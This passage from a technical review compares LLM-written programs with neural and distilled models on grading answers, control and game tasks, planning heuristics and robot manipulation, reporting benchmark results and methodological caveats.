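| Prometheus, GPT-4 | 97.2% | 52.2% | $363.97 |
| Prometheus, programs | 92.2% | 55.8% | $7.21 |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | 90.2% | 57.5% | $296.37 |
| JudgeLM, programs | 82.8% | 61.6% | $6.49 |

Student models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher on their own datasets, where GPT-4 also supplied the correct answers. On the outside test, where they didn't have that advantage, students trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher than they did.

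This is weaker evidence for programs than it appears. Guessing would score about 50% on RewardBench, so none of the four reward models did well. Results on adversarial pairs were inconsistent. On one such set, the Prometheus model trained on programs scored 15% and the one trained on GPT-4's verdicts scored 40%, but with JudgeLM the program-trained model did better, scoring 45% against 35%. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, whereas the model that wrote the programs came out in 2026, so a reward model trained on a current model's verdicts might well do better.

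An earlier version of PAJAMA produced nearly the opposite result. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the programs, and the reward models started from Gemma-2B. With Prometheus data, the reward model distilled from GPT-4 scored 91.9% on RewardBench's chat questions and 82.3% on reasoning, against 75.0% and 59.5% for the one distilled from the programs. The programs' model was ahead only on the hardest chat questions, by two points. In the 2026 test, the reward model distilled from GPT-4 scored only 68.4% on chat and 55.7% on reasoning, despite starting from a larger model. It had about a third as many training pairs, which may explain part of the drop. The rest is unexplained, so the programs' four-point lead could reflect poor training of the reward model they were compared with.

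### Testing for bias and editing the programs

Language models that grade answers can respond to superficial features. To measure this, Huang and colleagues took pairs of equally good answers and altered one without improving its content, for example by adding headings and emojis, inventing references or padding the text. They also swapped the order of the two answers. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that changed.

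They then gave Claude Code, a coding agent, a description of each content bias and asked it to revise the programs. Among other changes, the agent removed bonus points for numbered lists, bullet points and headers with colons.

| Flip rate (%) | Programs | Programs after editing | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Formatting added | 23.1 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 10.0 |
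| References invented | 20.3 | 17.3 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Gendered wording | 7.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Padding added | 9.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Average of all five | 12.1 | 7.6 | 15.6 | 13.7 |

The programs have the lowest average because each one scores a single answer at a time, so answer order cannot affect them. Without the row for order, the original programs average 15.1%, worse than both language models. Editing the programs lowered this to 9.5%, level with Qwen2.5-14B but still above Gemma's 6.1%.

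Editing reduced every content bias by this measure, which is good evidence that an agent can repair LLM-written programs. One other measure got worse, as the answer with added formatting won 53% of the time after editing, up from 49%, though an unbiased judge would also pick it about 50% of the time if the answers were equally good. Huang and colleagues do not report whether the edited programs still picked the better answer in ordinary pairs as often as before.

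ExecJudges' developers had no such luck. They tried four ways of correcting their programs:

- Having Opus revise the shared code that turns answers into grades changed alpha on new topics by between −0.014 and +0.003.
- Letting Opus revise the guidance in its own prompt lowered alpha on new topics by 0.010.
- Showing Opus each program's errors on the 16 labeled passages cut those errors from 9–12% to 3–4%. On other passages, alpha changed by no more than 0.006.
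- Adding guidelines that Opus had derived from ten graded topics lowered alpha on other topics by 0.017 for DL 2019 and 0.037 for DL 2021.

Claude Code had been told what was wrong with the PAJAMA programs, and the test then checked for the same faults. A bonus for bullet points is also one identifiable piece of code that an agent can delete. Opus had only examples of wrong grades and had to infer the general rule behind them. It could easily write a condition that corrected the grade for a particular passage, but it learned little from this about what an assessor would accept elsewhere. XCON's maintainers, unlike Opus, could ask an expert why a configuration was wrong, and ripple-down rules depend on such explanations.

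### Sending uncertain cases to a model

PAJAMA can also pass a pair of answers to a language model when its programs disagree or their combined vote is close. This worked best with weak models. OLMo-2-7B alone was right on 75.0% of pairs, and the programs alone were right on about 78%. When the programs sent the model the most uncertain 32% of pairs, the combination was right on 80.0% and ran 2.9 times as fast as the model alone.

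With a strong model, the programs save time but lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B scored 87.7% on its own and 84.8% when it judged only the most uncertain 42% of pairs and the programs judged the rest. The programs therefore agreed on the wrong answer for some pairs that the model would have judged correctly. Still, using the programs' votes to choose which pairs to send to the model worked about as well as using a separate network trained on 78,930 examples to make that choice.

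Disagreement was less informative in ExecJudges. The share of documents on which a topic's three programs disagreed did not correlate significantly with how well they did on that topic. This test compared whole topics, so disagreement might still help to identify individual documents. But ExecJudges' three programs come from the same prompt and can miss the same things, whereas PAJAMA's apply different criteria. On the cold bridging passage, all three searched for the same phrases, which the passage didn't contain, so their votes would not have prompted a router to send it to Sonnet.

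### When writing programs costs less

Writing the three ExecJudges programs costs $0.17 to $0.24 per topic without labels and $0.20 to $0.49 with 16 labels. Grading with them then costs almost nothing. Sonnet, given the same labels, costs about $0.60 per 1,000 short passages, so a $0.21 set of programs becomes cheaper after about 350 passages. For longer documents, which cost $2.00 per 1,000 with Sonnet, the break-even point is about 200 documents. DL 2019 to 2021 have just over 200 graded passages per topic, so Sonnet would have been cheaper there. TREC-COVID has about 1,400 per topic, enough for the programs to cost less, but Sonnet's accuracy advantage was also largest there.

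The classifier needs no paid model and trains in 13 seconds per topic on a graphics card. It mainly requires the assessor's time, especially at the 100 to 200 labels per topic it needs to do well.

In PAJAMA, judging a Prometheus pair with GPT-4 costs about 1.8 cents, so the $7.21 spent on programs is recovered after about 400 pairs. A cheaper teacher would raise that number. The calculation leaves out the labeled pairs used to select and weight the programs, although cutting the weighting set to 5% of its size changed accuracy by less than half a point.

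## Game and control programs against neural policies

Unlike the grading programs, programs that drive a car or play a game are policies, so their mistakes can compound. Researchers have long argued that policies written as programs generalize better than neural ones, because a short program uses few inputs and is less able to pick up coincidences from training. Most of their evidence comes from networks trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, so it is only weak evidence about distilled students. But it does help distinguish whether a network fails in new conditions because of the network itself or because of how it was trained.

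### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

The claim rests partly on a 2018 experiment by Abhinav Verma and colleagues with TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They trained neural drivers on one track and tested them on others. They also used an automated search to find a short program that could do the same job. The search generated candidate programs in a small language, tuned their numbers to copy a neural driver's actions, and then improved the most promising one based on how well it drove. The program was therefore in a sense distilled from a neural network, and neither a person nor a language model wrote it.

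One program in this language sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the center line and 0.40 otherwise. Its output is 3.97 times the gap between the target and the current engine speed, plus 0.01 times the sum of recent gaps, plus 48.79 times the latest drop in engine speed. Engineers call this a PID controller and also use it in cruise control.

The neural drivers were faster on the tracks they had trained on, but all three crashed on every new track, while the programs finished. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the cause was speed. A driver that never needs to slow down in training will not slow down for a sharper turn. They therefore trained new networks with a more cautious reward:

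reward = β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V · |d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the center. The original experiment used β = 1. When the car points straight along the track, the reward is V · (β − |d|), so going faster increases the reward only while |d| is less than β. Setting β to 0.5 halves that limit.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Networks finishing, β = 0.5 |
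|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | All 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | All 4 |

Most networks that had learned their training track now finished the new tracks too, so using a network did not by itself cause the crashes. Those trained on Aalborg lapped all three of their tracks faster than the program did, so the new networks did not succeed just by driving slowly.

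Training was unreliable, and more than half the networks never completed a lap of the track they were trained on. A developer can discard those, but the three or four that lapped G-Track-1 and then failed on other tracks are more worrying because they had passed the obvious test. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that a better search would have found faster programs and that these would have crashed, but they did not test this.

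### Fewer inputs on grid worlds

KAREL is a set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a grid, avoiding walls and handling markers. In 2021 Dweep Trivedi and colleagues compared neural networks with LEAPS, a system that searches for programs in a small robot language. They trained all the systems on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells, then tested them on 100 × 100 grids.

The language lets the programs check only whether the neighboring cells are clear and whether there is a marker. One of the original networks received the whole grid as input. Another received only the information available to the programs, but used an *LSTM*, a network with a memory of earlier steps, which is harder to train.

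Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small, plain network the programs' limited view plus the robot's last action. The network needs the last action because the cells around a robot on a staircase can look the same whether it is climbing or descending. The table shows the average score on small grids, then on large ones, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | LSTM, nearby cells | Plain network, nearby cells and last action |
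|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The plain network matched the programs on two tasks and beat them on two more. In the maze, a robot that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in mazes of any size. On Harvester, in which the robot gathers markers, both kinds of policy failed on the large grid. The LSTM's poor results suggest that the network has to be easy to train as well as have a narrow view.

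Part of the programs' original advantage therefore came from the people who designed the language and decided what the robot needed to know. Such knowledge can also be built into a network's inputs. This is harder for a student model that reads radiology reports, because nobody knows in advance which words will matter.

Results were more mixed on a parking task, in which a car has to leave a space between two parked cars and the test spaces are tighter than the training ones. The program switches between steps such as "forward and left until the car in front is close" and "back and right". Averaged over all training runs, the programs' success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in testing. The networks' rate fell much further, from 86% to 18%, but was still slightly higher. However, two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, which none of the 15 networks did.

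### Tasks that need a stack or a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues think programs have a firmer advantage on tasks that require a growing list. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, in which following a wall may not lead to the goal. *Breadth-first search* solves it with a queue:

1. Put the starting cell in the queue.
2. Take the cell at the front of the queue. If it is the goal, stop.
3. Otherwise, add each open neighbor not yet visited to the back of the queue, along with the path that leads to it.
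4. Go back to step 2.

Nearer cells leave the queue first, so the first path to reach the goal is the shortest. The same few lines of code work in any maze because the queue grows as needed. A *stack* is a similar list in which the newest item comes out first. A typical recurrent network has to store its memory in a fixed set of numbers, 64 in this experiment, and learn how to use them.

A language model, Qwen 2.5-Coder, wrote a breadth-first search after 21 rounds of revision. The search solved every test maze, at the training size of 20 × 20 and at 100 × 100. The networks averaged 0.09 and 0.11. But the comparison has the same flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues found in earlier work. The program reads the full map of walls and the goal's position, whereas the task as they describe it lets the robot sense only nearby cells. They acknowledge that the search has to "jump around" the maze in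 a way a robot can't.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer test, although its tasks involve classifying strings rather than control. Programs and networks learned from the same 200 correctly labeled examples. GPT-5-Thinking wrote up to five programs after seeing 100 of them, and the other 100 determined which program to keep. One task was to decide whether two kinds of brackets match up correctly. The usual method stores each opening bracket on a stack and removes it when its partner arrives. On strings of 100 characters, the program was right every time, while networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters scored 49 to 53%, about chance. At shorter lengths, the chosen programs were only approximately right, with 77 to 91% accuracy.

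In another task, the label depends on whether ten unknown positions in a string of 100 bits contain an odd number of 1s. A network that has found nine of the ten positions still does no better than chance, so partial progress does not lower its training error. The networks stayed near 50% accuracy even with 100,000 examples, whereas the program scored 100%.

These results also apply to distillation, even though the labels were true answers rather than a teacher's. GPT-5-Thinking could write a perfect program for the bracket strings, but when it labeled them directly, with tools and all 200 examples available, it scored only 59%. A student trained on those labels would learn mostly noise. Correct labels would not necessarily make the student accurate either, as the networks trained on 100,000 examples show.

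Singhal and colleagues chose most of these tasks because a short program solves them. On five ordinary datasets, including one for predicting people's income, the programs ranked first on one and were within two points of the best conventional method on the other four.

### Program Distillation and its 27 control tasks

The Program Distillation project is the largest comparison of LLM-written programs with neural policies. Its benchmark, PDBench, has 27 public tasks, ranging from blackjack to making a simulated humanoid walk. Each task starts with a working but crude program. A language model runs experiments, reads the results and revises the code, and the system keeps the best-performing version. A final test uses new random starting conditions.

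Zheng and colleagues convert each result to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the pole-balancing task lasts at most 500 steps, so a program that drops the pole after 250 scores 0.5. The crude starting programs averaged 0.204. PPO in the table is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

| Policy | 11 tasks with discrete actions | 16 with continuous actions | All 27 | Hours to build | Seconds to run the tests |
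|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.864 | 0.633 | 0.728 | 23.0 | 96 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Sol | 0.846 | 0.524 | 0.655 | 16.6 | 74 |
| Programs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.588 | 0.343 | 0.443 | 11.8 | 62 |
| PPO networks | 0.733 | 0.603 | 0.656 | 5.1 | 147 |

About three quarters of the lead over PPO comes from the tasks with discrete actions, such as choosing left or right. Only five of the ten language models wrote programs that beat PPO. GLM-5.3 scored anywhere from 0.466 to 0.722 depending on which coding tool it worked in. Running GLM-5.3 five times and keeping the best program for each task raised its score from 0.718 to 0.746, but took 400 hours instead of 38.

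Progress came in jumps, with the first successful revision accounting for an average of 69% of a run's total improvement. Structural changes to the code succeeded about as often as changes to its numbers, roughly a third of the time, but a typical successful structural change produced over six times as much improvement.

Several features weaken the comparison with networks:

- Zheng and colleagues trained each network only once, so luck could explain some of the difference, particularly the gap of 0.03 on continuous tasks.
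- Training stopped after a million steps at most, which may be too few for the harder tasks.
- The final test changed the random starting conditions but not the task, so it does not measure accuracy under distribution shift.
- The programs ran on an ordinary processor and the networks on a graphics card. A robot that falls over early also finishes its test sooner, so a short running time isn't necessarily a good sign.
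- The networks learned from rewards, not from a frontier model.

The number of training steps can change whether programs or neural policies do better. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-written programs with PPO on six Atari games. The programs won all six when PPO had 100,000 training steps, but PPO won three when it had 20 million. The programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps on most of the games.

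A language model may also have read about a public benchmark during training. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, found Gemini 3 Pro reproducing a maze layout from public documentation, so they designed a new maze and randomly generated grid worlds. Gemini's programs matched the best reinforcement-learning method on these too, although both failed on two of the five grids. The programs matched or beat the best reinforcement-learning method in 15 of 19 environments overall.

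The programs did poorly at setting the force in each joint of a simulated robot. Ahmed and colleagues reduced this problem by having the language model write code to calculate useful quantities, such as posture and the difference between limbs, and using a numerical search to find how strongly each quantity should affect each joint. One simulated runner covered 212 meters in 1,000 steps, but the humanoid hardly moved and earned most of its score by staying upright.

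Learned policies do not always handle hard tasks better than programs. In *COvolve* (2026), PPO networks scored near zero in the harder environments of a grid-world benchmark. The language model's programs also failed when it wrote them directly for the hardest environments, and succeeded only when it worked up from easier ones.

### Changing the physics

Ahmed and colleagues ran a test under changed conditions, which PDBench lacks. They used Flappy Bird, a game in which the player flaps to steer a bird through gaps between pipes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote three programs for the normal game. The researchers then made eight versions of the game with altered gravity, air resistance, flap strength, pipe speed or gap size.

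All three programs survived all 20,000 steps of the test under stronger gravity, added drag, narrower gaps and a rise in gravity partway through. Where a program failed, the researchers kept its code and searched for better numerical values. This restored full survival in three of five cases. New values could not fix reversed gravity, which requires different code because flapping then pushes the bird the wrong way.

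This is good evidence that a program's structure can still work when its settings no longer do, and that the settings can be repaired without using the language model again. PPO also learned the normal game, with about 93 times as much practice. Ahmed and colleagues report no results for it under the altered physics, so a network might have done just as well.

Readable code also makes some repairs obvious. In Pong, one program moved its paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and reduced the margin of error, and the score rose from −8 to +18. But across the Atari runs, 72% of episodes scored below the best program found up to then, so the system had to store that program rather than rely on the latest version.

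### Code that checks for illegal moves

Games have exact rules, which language models often break. In a 2025 chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the same model write a program that checks its moves. If the program rejects a move, the model gets a warning and tries again. To develop the program, the system plays the game until a move is illegal or the code crashes, then gives the model the error to correct. Developing the program took 14.5 rounds on average.

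The finished programs accepted no illegal moves in 145 text games, each tested in ten runs of 1,000 steps. With its checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. However, the legality test doesn't count legal moves that a program wrongly rejects, so a chess checker that forbade castling would still get a perfect score if every move it accepted was legal. Ten runs may also miss rare situations.

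Lou and colleagues then had the model write the whole policy as code for 16 one-player games, with no language model used during play. These programs averaged a reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than the one that wrote them, averaged 0.844 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 did better on five games and the code on three, with ties on the rest, so the two were about equal. Testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640, while running the code cost almost nothing. Two-player games are harder to write as code because the policy has to anticipate an opponent. Lou and colleagues did not train a student network on either model's play.

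### Planning heuristics written by language models

Planning software looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. It decides which possibilities to explore first by using a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how many actions remain. A Stockfish evaluation guides search in much the same way.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models for 25 heuristics for each of eight problem types and kept the one that solved the most training tasks. For the blocks problem, DeepSeek R1 wrote a rule that adds 1 for every misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block with two others on top therefore adds 5.

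The test problems were much larger than the training ones, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 problems, the best learned heuristic solved 371, and the best general-purpose heuristic written by people solved 324. R1's code was at a disadvantage because it ran in a slow Python planner while the others used fast C++ software.

The two heuristics tied in total, but their results differed widely by type of problem. The learned heuristic did better on five types and R1's on two. R1's heuristic made up the difference on transport problems, where it solved 59 of 90 and the learned heuristic solved 28. The learned heuristic is a statistical model rather than a neural network, so the result is only indirect evidence about student models.

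A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 also wrote heuristics, but 64.5% of them crashed on every training task, compared with 8.5% of R1's. Its best heuristics solved 214 problems. A small distilled model may thus be a poor choice for writing the rules, even where the rules take little compute to run.

In planning, the search checks every action against the rules of the problem, so a bad heuristic can make the planner run out of time but can't produce an invalid plan. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to finding the lowest-cost plan. A language model writes code that chooses which parts of a problem to simplify, and the planner uses the simplified versions to calculate an estimate that never exceeds the true cost. This guarantees that the first plan found is the lowest-cost one. The generated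 code matched or beat the best existing method on four of seven types of problem.

### The missing comparison with a student

No published study appears to compare an LLM-written control program with a student network trained on the same LLM's play, though two from 2026 come close.

Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had an LLM-written program demonstrate tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. A network learned from the program's successful attempts, then continued by trial and error. On the harder tasks, it made early progress while a network without demonstrations stayed near zero for most of training. It also picked up the program's mistakes and had to unlearn them. Kadkol and Wong therefore tried a second method, which teaches the network how promising each situation is without favoring any action. In both methods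 the network later learns from rewards, so the results don't show how a network trained only to imitate the program would compare with it.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) trained a small neural network on a language model's decisions about defending simulated computer networks, again followed by reinforcement learning. The neural network's results varied less between training runs than those of a PPO agent without a teacher, although PPO overtook it on a network of seven computers. The study did not compare either agent with a program.

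The time needed to collect training data may be one reason why nobody has run the direct test. Zheng and colleagues had GLM-5.3 choose every action in one pole-balancing episode. It kept the pole up for all 500 steps but took 9.4 hours, or about 67 seconds per action. At that rate, collecting 10,000 examples for a student model one after another would take nearly eight days. GLM-5.3 wrote programs for all 27 tasks in 38 hours.

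## Robot arms: written programs and policies trained on demonstrations

Many game and control programs can read the exact state of their world, such as the angle of a pole, but a robot arm has to use a camera to find a bowl before it can pick it up. The usual neural approach is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs the arm's next movements. As with other policies, its small errors can compound.

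Vision-language-action models learn mostly from recordings of people steering robots by remote control, so they are only partial evidence about models distilled from a frontier model. A few recent experiments are closer to distillation because the demonstrations come from a program that a frontier model wrote.

### Moving the objects and changing the goal

Developers compare most VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Its test scenes barely differ from the training scenes, and leading models succeed in over 90% of trials. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) altered the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the goal and the background. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed, the policy still reached for where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When objects were moved far enough from their usual positions, success fell to zero.

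Comparisons between VLAs and programs mostly use two of these changes. The position test moves the objects but keeps the instruction. The task test uses a new instruction in the same scene, such as opening the bottom drawer instead of the middle one.

### What a robot program consists of

A robot program is ordinary Python that calls functions for seeing and moving. One function might outline every object that matches the phrase "black bowl", and another might calculate the joint angles that bring the hand to a given point. The first function is usually a neural network, which is why Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, call their programs "neurosymbolic". Comparing such a program with a VLA therefore tests the decision logic and gives little evidence about whether rules or networks are better at perception. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) argues for going further and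 running code without any vision-language model or VLA after development.

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms. The models did well with high-level functions that people had designed and much worse when they had to combine basic ones. None matched human-written programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time.

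That is one of the few comparisons of human-written and LLM-written rules, but the conditions favored the humans. Seven of the paper's authors wrote the programs and debugged them until they worked, while each model got one attempt. The models are also old. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that Claude Opus 5 later reached 99.0% on the same benchmark with very few ready-made functions, though it worked out its moves during the trial.

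### Encore

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encore*, gave the debugging to a coding agent as well, again Claude Opus 5. For each task, the process runs as follows:

1. Software condenses three recorded demonstrations into evidence that the agent can search. It keeps the camera images from moments when the gripper opens or closes or the hand turns sharply, a table of gripper events, and the path and commands.
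2. The agent studies this evidence and writes a program for the altered task. The demonstrations show neither the new layout nor the new goal, so for a new goal the agent gets demonstrations of two related tasks and has to combine them.
3. It runs the program from 15 starting arrangements, works out what went wrong and revises. A typical task took four versions and half an hour.
4. It freezes one version, which then runs from 50 new arrangements without the agent.

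Kang and colleagues did this for 30 tasks under both tests, giving 60 programs and 3,000 trials. The programs succeeded in 2,889 trials (96.3%). The table compares these results with those of pi-0.5, a leading VLA, and two other systems in which language models write the program. CaP-Agent0, from the CaP-X project, writes and revises its code during the trial. ASPIRE's agents study a record of each failed run, repair the program and save useful repairs in a shared library.

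| System | Objects moved | Goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 25% | 1% |
| CaP-Agent0 | 20% | 16% |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 67% |
| ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5 | 90% | 89% |
| Encore, no demonstrations | 96% | 94% |
| Encore, three demonstrations | 97% | 96% |

Pi-0.5 is a single network trained on human demonstrations of all the original tasks, and it had no training on the altered versions before the test. Encore's agent, by contrast, wrote a separate program for each altered task after practicing on it.

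That practice contributed far more than the demonstrations did. Without demonstrations, the first draft almost never worked, but the final programs still succeeded in 94.9% of trials. When Kang and colleagues kept the demonstrations but removed the step in which the agent tests its program, successes on nine of the tasks fell from 440 to 117 out of 450. The 96.3% result is therefore good evidence that an agent can quickly repair a program for a changed scene, but weaker evidence that a program would still work after a change nobody had prepared it for.

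ASPIRE's performance also depends on the language model, and its overall score rose from 71.7% to 89.3% when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues report that on ten long tasks it had not practiced, ASPIRE succeeded 4.7% of the time with an empty library and 30.5% with repairs from 90 other tasks. But the library has some of the problems of XCON's rule base. For one of the ten tasks, turning on a stove and placing a coffee pot on it, success in the task test fell from 68% to 26% as the library grew from 50 source tasks to 90.

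### The drawer and the plate

Of Encore's 60 programs, 56 succeeded in at least 90% of their trials. Another failed all 50 of its trials, accounting for nearly half of the 111 total failures. A small difference in how the gripper touches an object can make a program succeed or fail in every trial.

In the drawer task, the instruction asks for the bottom drawer, but the demonstrations show someone opening the middle one. The program written with demonstrations succeeded in all 50 trials, and the one written without them failed in all 50. Both programs locate the handles in much the same way, from the camera's depth measurements and without a neural network. The bottom handle is 48 millimeters above the table, too low for the horizontal hand to pinch it from the side, and the slot behind it is too narrow for the closed fingers. The agent without demonstrations wrote 33 versions of its program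 and found no grip that worked. It concluded that the robot could not engage the handle, and settled on a final program that opens the other two drawers instead.

The demonstrations contained the missing detail. The person had tilted the wrist 15 to 36 degrees below horizontal and pressed down while pulling outward. The other agent copied this by resting the open fingertips on top of the bar and dragging, and the drawer opened. Like McDermott's experts, the demonstrators knew something that the written instruction left out.

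The demonstrations did not help in the plate task, where the robot has to put a plate on top of a cabinet. The agent with demonstrations gave up after 11 versions because it decided that no secure grip would reach the cabinet, and its program scored 0 of 50. The agent without them kept trying for 23 versions, found a grip that lifts the plate along an arc, and scored 50 of 50.

A program that always fails is easy to catch before anyone relies on it, but the agents had more trouble with failures that gave no signal during development. In a follow-up on eight other tasks with doors, drawers and knobs, an ordinary pinch failed on both a microwave door and a bottom drawer. The microwave door forced the gripper's jaws apart, so the agent noticed and found another method on its own. At the drawer, the jaws closed on air, and only the agent that had the demonstrator's recorded movements solved the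 task.

### Chargers, keys and screws

Kang and colleagues also tried Encore on 22 tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for a simulated robot with two arms. With or without demonstrations, every program scored zero on the six tasks that require precise contact: plugging in a charger, inserting a key, fastening screws, making toast, storing a laptop and hanging mugs.

On ten other tasks, many of which had vague instructions, programs succeeded in 95 of 450 trials with demonstrations and in none without them. One agent asked for a tower of blocks wrote that "the manipulation is solved; the target structure is not known."

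Later programs have managed some of the contact tasks. Li and colleagues describe RAX, whose coding agent explores the training scenes before it freezes a program. Its program for plugging in a charger succeeded in 26% of trials after four practice episodes and 94% after eight, but RAX never scored above 39% at hanging mugs. ACE-CaP-0 used real arms to develop a program that plugged in a charger in 26 of 30 trials. Force sensing also helps. In the FORCA experiment, programs that could read forces opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all ten trials of each task, while programs that could not read forces opened the drawer in four trials and turned the handle in one.

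So the six zeros reflect the limits of Encore's setup more than the limits of code, and they aren't evidence in favor of VLAs. On the seven RoboDojo tasks that RAX attempted, its programs averaged 78.3%, while the best policy trained on demonstrations averaged 24.9%.

### Wrong instructions and unequal practice

Part of pi-0.5's poor result comes from a fault in the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboDuo* that LIBERO-PRO's official procedure takes the instruction from the task's file name, which doesn't change when the task is altered. For example, the policy is told to open the middle drawer but scored on whether it opens the bottom one, so a score near zero is guaranteed. When the instructions matched the tasks, their copy of pi-0.5 scored between 11% and 61% on the four groups of altered tasks.

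The next table shows this alongside the tasks each system practiced on. All five rows cover the same three groups of LIBERO tasks under both tests. RHO is a useful comparison because, like pi-0.5, it practiced only on the original tasks.

| System | Practice before the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5, published scores | Original tasks | 12.8% |
| pi-0.5, matching instruction | Original tasks | 38.8% |
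| pi-0.5, matching instruction | Original tasks and 90 others | 47.5% |
| RHO programs | Original tasks | 45.0% |
| Encore programs | Each altered task | 96.3% |

When pi-0.5 gets the right instruction and similar practice, RHO's programs lead it by about 6 points instead of about 32. If pi-0.5 also trains on the 90 other tasks, it does slightly better than the programs. The comparison isn't exact, because the results come from different laboratories and the corrected pi-0.5 also did better than the published one when only the positions changed, which the file names can't explain. On the unaltered tasks, Encore and pi-0.5 both score about 98.5%.

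Programs may still need less practice to adapt. Li and colleagues report that RAX explored the original scenes and at most five episodes with altered layouts, then succeeded in 76.0% of trials in the position test. The best published result for a trained policy on that test was 42.3%.

These comparisons also leave out most of the changes a robot encounters in use. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests seven: camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and layout. In the official setup, which *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes, policies train only on standard LIBERO data. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) scored 98.3% under changed lighting, 82.1% with a changed layout and 69.7% with a moved camera. Adding perturbed scenes to the training data makes policies more robust on this test, and is somewhat like the practice that Encore's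 agent had.

### Programs that teach a network

A working program can also produce training data. Li and colleagues describe EmbodiedSWE, a system in which a coding agent solves a task in simulation and the checked solution is turned into many successful runs. After training on 500 such runs of a lamp task, pi-0.5 controlled a real robot that grasped the lampshade in all ten trials and unscrewed the bulb in two. Without this training, pi-0.5 managed neither step.

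A network trained this way can outperform its teacher because developers train it only on the teacher's successful runs. In RobotGPT, an early example, code written by ChatGPT succeeded 38.5% of the time, and a network trained on the code's movements succeeded 91.5% of the time.

Programs may also produce better training data than people for some purposes. In the PyRUA-DataFarm project, a coding agent rebuilt five real tasks in simulation and wrote programs to perform them, and a video model made the results look like real footage. Policies trained on 100 of these runs per task succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and colored light, the scores fell to 87 and 46. Setting up a task cost about $21, and each extra run cost about 80 cents.

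A program can also demonstrate how to recover from a mistake, which recordings of competent people rarely show. The agent in *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) looks for situations where a VLA fails, then writes programs that start from those situations and finish the task. As in DAgger, the VLA gets examples from situations it reaches itself. *Agentic-Teacher* cautions that a program that finishes the task is not necessarily a good example for the VLA to learn from.

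*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest thing to a direct test of programs against a student model. Language-model agents wrote programs for simulated tasks. In a separate condition, an agent trained a student, pi-0.5, on runs produced by such programs. The student's movements therefore came indirectly from a frontier model, although pi-0.5 had already learned a great deal from other robot data.

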